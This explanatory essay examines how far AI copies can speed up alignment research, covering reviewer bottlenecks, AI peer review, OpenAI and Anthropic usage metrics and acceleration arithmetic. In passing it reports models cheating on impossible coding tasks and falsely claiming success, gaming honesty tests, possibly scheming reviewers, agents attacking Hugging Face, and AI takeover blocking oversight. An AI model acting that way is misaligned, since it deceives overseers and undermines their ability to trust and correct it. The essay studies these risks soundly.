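The paper calls this a "fuzzy" task, meaning one without clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as telling whether a photo contains a bus, which anyone can do even if they can't write down a rule. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments corrected them. A developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may deploy it before anyone corrects the mistake.

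### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorted research by how people evaluate it. He thought the easiest kind to automate was "number go up" research, where one measurement defines progress. In "normal science", which includes biology and most experimental alignment work, researchers have to interpret their results, but they can usually test an interpretation with another experiment. Experiments and formal proofs are little help in evaluating conceptual research, so people can only think and argue about it. His examples were philosophy, futurism, some political debates and, within alignment, identifying new threats and planning for systems that nobody can test yet.

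These categories depend on how people check the work, not on how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research, because it made predictions that others could test.

Carlsmith worried most about evaluating conceptual research, where people disagree far more persistently than in the sciences. Adding reviewers may not help. He doubted that a giant team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone broke the job into small questions and AI systems debated the answers in front of them.

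Another option is to evaluate the process that produced the work. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. Developers could similarly train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. One commenter objected that this might only measure how convincing the model's answers are. Convincing answers could be correct on every problem that people can check but wrong at the next level of difficulty.

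Carlsmith proposed automating experimental alignment research first. Large numbers of copies could then test ways of evaluating conceptual work, including debates between AI systems and tools for looking inside models. He was cautiously optimistic that developers could build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He assumed that making superintelligence safe would take a lot more conceptual work, which the copies could help with later.

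He was also reassured that companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem, since they want to automate biology and their own AI research, where evaluation is also difficult. Another commenter disagreed. A company could give an AI some money, wait to see whether it made a billion dollars, and reward it only after a year of legal checks, without anyone having to judge its plans in advance. That arrangement doesn't work for alignment, because if the failure is an AI taking control, people may no longer be able to withhold the reward. The objection seems right about long-term safety, though it matters less for failures like sycophancy that developers can observe and correct.

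### The judgement inside an experiment

Another objection to Carlsmith's distinction between experimental and conceptual work is that experiments also rest on conceptual judgement. A commenter had found two very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would probably reproduce both figures. According to the commenter, the people who reported one of the figures had made a wrong assumption without noticing, and had really measured how long the chemical took to clear the gap between cells, which happens before cells reabsorb it.

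The same thing could easily happen in alignment. A training method might raise a model's honesty score by making the model better at recognizing honesty tests. A thousand copies could repeat the experiment and all get the same score. The commenter expected that some existing alignment experiments do not measure what researchers think they measure.

Carlsmith agreed that ordinary science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but he would still call the work experimental because once somebody suggests that the brain figures measure two different things, researchers can design an experiment to find out. The commenter replied that this covers only the suggestions a reviewer makes. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a particular idea is missing, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing.

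Carlsmith answered that AI companies would face the same difficulty in their capabilities research, and the commenter roughly agreed. The difficulty is therefore a weaker reason to think alignment is uniquely hard to automate, but it still limits what extra copies can do. They can suggest many possible flaws in an experiment for people to check, but if a thousand copies find none, they may all be missing the same one.

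### Researchers who don't "stack"

Soares claimed that alignment researchers don't "stack", because skilled newcomers start new directions. He based this partly on experience, having tried several ways of getting capable research leaders to work in the same direction and failed. He thought assistants and other support might double one such leader's speed. In his view, few people have any intuition about where a solution might lie, and there are so many possible directions that two such people rarely share one.

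He illustrated this with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's vision succeeds after 30 years of study, so the first success comes 30 years after the first person starts, however many others join. One reply pointed out that real projects would take varying amounts of time. If those times are exponentially distributed with an average of 30 years, the first of n independent projects succeeds after 30/n years on average. Another reply agreed that separate projects are worth trying but noted that each might need some minimum time. The last column below uses an illustrative minimum of ten years.

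| Separate visions | Always 30 years | Random, averaging 30 years | At least 10 years, averaging 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

Separate visions can therefore save a lot of time without adding to one another. Most of the saving in the last column comes from the first ten visions. The figures in all three columns also depend on somebody recognizing the successful vision.

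Other commenters thought the problem was temporary. A young field has to explore, and more researchers will join the same programme once a few directions look promising. Even failed attempts map out the problem, so newcomers can start closer to a solution. Some of the separation may also come from the culture of the field. Academic journals push researchers to build on earlier work, while online alignment forums tend to reward people for inventing their own approach. But one commenter estimated that new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature and knew of no case in which anyone had sped this up, so the problem could still last for decades.

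Soares's reasons apply less well to AI copies, since a developer can tell 1,000 of them to develop one programme. The copies would be less useful for trying separate approaches, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. People would still have to decide which programmes should get the copies, and they disagree about that now.

### When people can read only 200 of 1,000 results

Suppose 1,000 copies each produce one result a day. A person needs two hours to review a result, and the company has 50 people who review for eight hours a day. They have 400 hours between them, so they can read 200 results. In general:

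results read per day = min(copies × results per copy, reviewers × hours per day / hours per review)

With 2,000 copies, the reviewers would still read 200 results but leave 1,800 unread instead of 800. To read all the original 1,000, the company would need 250 reviewers or would have to cut each review to 24 minutes. Otherwise, the backlog would reach 24,000 results after 30 days, and the same 50 people would need another 120 days to clear it.

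This limit hardly affects tuning against a benchmark, because a program can score all 1,000 results and people can read the best few. It matters much more for conceptual work. After its April study, Anthropic suggested that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, rather than coming up with ideas. The search for bad behaviour falls in between. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of its agents produces many possibly worrying transcripts that a person must review.

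The company's reviewers could read a random 200 results and use them to judge the rest. If they find no serious errors, and would have noticed any that were there, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the results contain one. That could still leave more than ten serious errors in a day's work, and any particular error has an 80% chance of being in a result nobody read. Sampling may be acceptable when copies are looking for a better training method, since a bad result only wastes an experiment. It is much riskier if an unread result supports the argument that a new model is safe.

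Carlsmith suggested that human review need not delay the research, because copies could keep working while people read their output and step in only when they find a problem. However, some copies would then be building on results that no person had read.

### Can AI reviewers read the other 800?

AI reviewers could help a lot just by choosing what people read. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 results are sound, and an AI reviewer rejects 80% of the flawed results and 10% of the sound ones. It passes 270 results, of which 90 are sound. If the 50 people read 200 of those, they will see about 67 sound results, compared with 20 if they choose at random. However, the AI reviewer missed the flaws in the other 180 results it passed, and people may miss them too. Training a model on human approval makes this more likely, because the errors that survive training tend to be those that people don't notice.

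An 80% detection rate is realistic for errors with a definite location. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, ranging from typos to abstracts that contradicted the results. The best of 12 AI systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 12%.

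AI agents planted those errors, and other AI models decided whether each review had caught them, so the rates may not hold for natural mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues also left out judgements of a paper's significance and novelty because they are harder to quantify. Those judgements are closer to what a company would need to know about conceptual alignment research.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. Criticisms from a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 met all three standards 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no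 human had made.

The AI reviewers often didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread across several files, or exaggerated minor problems. Two AI reviewers also overlapped on 21% of criticisms, compared with 3% for two humans. In a sample of 60 papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that AI reviewers' scores were more correlated than human reviewers' scores. A company would therefore gain less from adding a second AI reviewer than from adding a second person.

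The scientists spent about 9.5 minutes on each criticism, and the AI reviewers made about four criticisms per paper, so a person could check an AI review in roughly 40 minutes. At that rate, the 50 people in the example could handle 600 results a day instead of 200. This estimate is optimistic because the scientists rated about 36 criticisms of each paper, which spread the time they spent getting to know it over many more criticisms. It also covers only the problems that the AI reviewer raised.

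### Reviewing arguments that nobody can score

Work on judging conceptual arguments is at an earlier stage. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, ethics, decision theory and other subjects. They asked experts to rate how good each critique was, because people can often agree that an objection is strong even when they disagree about the conclusion. For example, supporters and opponents of a moral theory may both accept that a certain objection to it is serious.

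The ratings suggest that experts can rate critiques fairly consistently, but slowly. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. After several experts rated the same 52 critiques, they spent seven to eight hours discussing them in meetings. If only the four people who rated all 52 attended, that would be about 30 hours of expert time, or 35 minutes per critique. After the discussions, only three of the large disagreements remained large. Many had come from reading the text differently, which suggests that clearer writing by AI researchers could save reviewers some time.

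The best model tested, GPT-5, was not far behind the experts. It scored 0.169 on a measure where 0 is perfect agreement with the experts' final average, while individual experts scored between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion. The tests date from September 2025, so newer models may well do better. But "thinking" modes, which let a model reason at length before answering, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it does not carry over to this kind of task.

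A bad review can be convincing, as one of Claude Opus 4's mistakes shows. It was grading a critique of a trick argument that claimed to derive a moral duty from facts alone. The argument's premises were that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. The critique objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave the critique almost no credit, because that premise only reports what she believes, and the moral claim enters with the assumption that she is always right. Claude Opus 4 called the critique excellent and gave it 0.9 out of 1, with a detailed explanation.

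If a company accepts results that only AI reviewers have read, it has to trust that the reviewers are not scheming, that they don't share the researchers' blind spots, and that their skill at finding planted errors carries over to conceptual questions. The reviewers may be dishonest even if they are not scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People could recheck a random sample of the AI reviews, but this works only if their own judgement is reliable.

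Some safety assessments already include AI review. One of Anthropic's model safety reports, for example, has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Such a review can catch mistakes, but it is weak evidence that the assessment is right if the model shares the assumptions behind it.

Researchers could measure some of this trust directly. The AI Security Institute's paper proposes having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team try to find them with AI help. It also suggests giving non-experts and AI assistants questions that only experts can reliably answer, then having experts check their answers.

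Another of its proposals would reduce the reading. Agents would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and a separate agent would test these by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. If copies condensed each day's 1,000 results into 50 papers, the 50 reviewers could read them all in two hours. But papers would do well on this test by matching the original conclusions, even wrong ones, so the reviewers would still have to find those errors themselves, with less of the original evidence.

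## What measures say more than a copy count?

In 2026, OpenAI began publishing figures on how its research staff use AI agents. These figures describe copies that people have used, whereas Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers were an estimate of what OpenAI's chips could do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September, reports the figure that attracted the most attention, which is that the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August.

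An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, so 3.1 agent-workdays make 24.8 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time.

Use was very uneven. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

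### Running time and output

Running time is a poor measure of what an agent achieves. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours adds one agent-workday to the total, even if a person would have spent only 20 minutes checking the same run. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach also adds one. If a new model does the same job in half the time, the total falls even though the agents have improved.

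Some press reports treated the figure as output anyway. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, opened by saying that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day that people work. OpenAI had written about agent-workdays "of effort", as Kahn correctly quoted further down. That wording is easy to misread, and OpenAI repeated the wording to business customers in *The work now within reach*. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, correctly explained that several agents can add running time at once and that the total does not establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity.

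Running time has since grown. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) put the average at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is nearly two agents running 24 hours a day. On an average day, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their busiest moment.

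Spending grew faster. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase could come from a switch to more expensive models or from changes in the agents' behavior.

### How often agents finish the job

Success rates are more informative than a copy count. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. The November report counts only tasks that agents completed without human help.

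| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second result a 75% failure rate. That may be too harsh, because the 75% would also include tasks that agents finished after a researcher stepped in.

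OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An agent-workday therefore often includes some human time.

Some of the improvement since March may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, rather than from better agents. Suppose agents did only the two kinds of work above and never got better at either. If monitoring grew from 20% of their tasks to 60%, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57%, nearly as large an increase as the one OpenAI measured on two-to-four-hour tasks. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more ambitious work over time, which would hide some of the agents' progress.

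A higher success rate can matter more than it seems to, because people have to check the failures too. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. At a 23% success rate, the average attempt saves 41 minutes of work and requires 30 minutes of checking, for a net gain of 11 minutes. Doubling the success rate to 46% raises the net gain to 53 minutes, almost five times as much. But if checking took an hour and a half, as it might for a conceptual argument about alignment, using the agent would waste time even at 46%.

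Later checking can also change the count of finished work. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A laboratory would reveal more by reporting how many results survived a month of checking than by reporting how many its agents produced.

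These success rates don't measure whether agents contribute good ideas. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning. In interviews for the November report, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. These accounts are anecdotal, but a regular record of where a laboratory's successful ideas came from would be very useful.

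OpenAI also reported that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77% from January through September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. It linked the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI called the figure a proxy for where researchers directed their effort. A 77% increase in effort could produce much less than 77% more progress, or much more if the agents made that effort more productive.

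In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes and reports other measures: how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index behind these figures weights each task by how long it would take a person, so a thousand trivial tasks do not count for more than one long project. Claude supplied some of the ratings, which is an obvious weakness.

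A share like this gives a rough idea of the possible speedup. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from Claude helping with the tasks that people lead.

### From copies to an acceleration factor

The acceleration factor measures how much AI speeds up progress. If a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in four weeks without AI, its acceleration factor is 4. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, uses this measure for progress in algorithms and converts its copy counts into an acceleration factor at each stage.

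In the scenario's March 2027, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer. The forecasters treat them as equal to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times faster. That is the labour of 1.5 million top programmers, but algorithmic progress becomes only about four times faster, because programming is just one part of research. The company is still short of good judgement about what to try and chips to try it with.

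By September 2027 in the scenario, the company runs 300,000 copies of a better model at about 50 times human speed, and progress is about 50 times faster. The number of copies has grown by half while the acceleration factor has grown more than tenfold, so the copy counts reflect very little of the change. Most of the difference comes from each copy's ability, since the new model is better at research than any human.

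These were forecasts, but there is now an estimate for a real company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. The team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

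Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose group wrote AI 2027, used METR's findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI alone had made Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is roughly 0.7, which added to the normal rate of 1 gives 1.7. According to Lifland and colleagues, this puts the real speedup five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

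The estimated acceleration is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why METR attributed so much of the acceleration to AI. Still, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and used it to measure how fast the company's models improve, which a copy count does not measure.

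### What a speedup of two says about labour

Doubling a company's overall progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the increase in labour from the overall speedup.

- Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Algorithmic progress has therefore tripled. If algorithms contributed two thirds of progress to begin with, it has grown 2.5-fold.
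- Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments has not changed, labour has to grow by the square of the speedup. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress that is two to three times faster, so this step gives 4 to 9 times the labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times.

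Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain of this kind to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten. With a parallelization exponent λ of 0.4, matching a tenfold increase in speed would take about 316 times as many researchers, or about 46 times as many with λ at 0.6. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

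A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller gain. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. For a team of ten, six people with agents would then be worth about as much as ten without them, so each person with agents would count as about 1.7 people. At λ = 0.4, losing four of the ten would slow the team by only about 18%, so the agents would have to make each remaining person 1.2 times as fast to compensate.

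The figures 1.2 and 12 are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the two companies' different models. People may not want to give up colleagues, even hypothetically, and some respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents rather than having none. Staff who estimate their own productivity may also overrate it, or think mainly of the tasks that agents do well. Neither number is as good as a measurement of progress.

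Code output is also an inconclusive measure. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from how much more code they produce. Suppose coding used to take half a researcher's time, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could only double their code output. A much larger increase would suggest that AI had sped up the other work too. But researchers might also be writing more code for each idea, or testing many more poor ideas because tests have become easier to run. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

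### A conversion worked from start to finish

Conversely, forecasters can convert a number of copies into an acceleration factor. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers adds a million copies, each exactly as good and as fast as one of its researchers. Assume that λ is 0.4 and that a tenth of the work, measured by the time it takes now, consists of steps that no number of copies can shorten.

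The laboratory now has 1,001,000 researchers, which is 1,001 times as many as before. At λ = 0.4, the work that copies can speed up goes 1,001^0.4, or about 16, times faster. Amdahl's law then gives the overall speedup:

speedup = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 15.9) = 6.4

A project that would have taken the 1,000 researchers ten years now takes about 19 months, including 12 months of work that copies cannot shorten.

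| Copies added | Speedup of the work that copies can shorten | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 million | 16 | 6.4 |
| 10 million | 40 | 8.2 |
| 100 million | 100 | 9.2 |

The overall speedup cannot reach 10. Going from 1 million copies to 10 million shortens the ten-year project by only another four months. The laboratory would gain more by halving the share of work that copies cannot shorten, to 5%. The speedup would then be 9.1 with the original million copies.

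The table also applies if the copies are not equal to researchers. If each did only a tenth as much useful work, a million would count as 100,000, and the speedup would be 4.1. A tenfold error in judging the copies' ability therefore changes the speedup by about a third. This holds only if the copies can do every kind of work that the researchers do. If they could do none of the conceptual work, for example, that work would belong in the share that copies cannot shorten, and the limit on the speedup would be much lower.

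The calculation may also discount the copies twice for the same problem. λ is supposed to describe duplicated effort, while the fixed tenth describes steps that have to wait for earlier ones. A forecaster who estimated λ by watching real teams could not easily separate the two, because a large team waiting for experiments also looks like a team with low returns to extra people. The speedup from a million copies is 16 if a λ of 0.4 already includes all the waiting, and 6.4 if it includes none. λ probably includes some of the waiting, so the speedup would lie somewhere in between.

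The example also assumes the laboratory has enough chips to run all its copies' experiments. A shortage would lower the result further, and could overlap with the fixed tenth in the same way, since waiting for a free chip is one reason steps take time.

### An experiment that varies the number of agents

Trammell has proposed replacing some of these guesses with measurements. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then give the groups better tools for coordinating and see whether that size changes.

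Every group starts from the same place and has the same amount of time, so the experiment helps separate λ from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, two things that historical data mix together. The separation is imperfect because a large group reaches the harder ideas sooner, so its final score understates how well its members work together. Researchers could correct for this by also recording how long each group takes to reach the same score.

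Anthropic's August study of ten alignment failures would be easy to adapt to measure λ. Suppose groups of 5, 50 and 500 agents all tried to reduce sycophancy in the same small model, starting from the same survey of existing methods. If 5 agents took 40 hours to close a fifth of the gap and 50 agents took 16, ten times as many agents would have worked 2.5 times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.4. If 500 agents then took 12 hours, λ for the second step would be only about 0.12, and the laboratory would know that it was close to the limit of what its coordination tools could handle.

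An alignment version would need several precautions:

- Researchers should score the final methods on benchmarks that the agents have never seen, so that lucky scores do not favour the larger groups.
- They should run the experiment once with a training chip for every agent and once with the same few chips for every group. The difference would show how much of the gain comes from extra experiments and how much from extra copies.
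- Each group size needs several runs, since repeated runs in the August study differed enough to hide a modest benefit from extra agents.
- People should record how many hours they spend checking each group's work, since a method is of little use until someone has confirmed that it does what the score suggests.

A large AI company could afford this. At the August study's $4 per agent-hour, 500 agents working for 48 hours would cost $96,000, and five such runs would cost $480,000, plus the chips for training. The runs with 5 and 50 agents would add about a tenth to that.

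The λ from such an experiment would apply to tuning methods against a score. For conceptual work, researchers could instead measure reviewing, by varying the number of copies in the AI Security Institute's proposed test with hidden errors. They would give the same flawed safety arguments to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies, then count the flaws each group finds and the false alarms people have to read. If 100 copies found 60% of the flaws and 1,000 found 62%, the other 900 copies would be adding almost nothing. The test would not measure how well copies can invent new concepts, because researchers cannot plant a concept that nobody has thought of.
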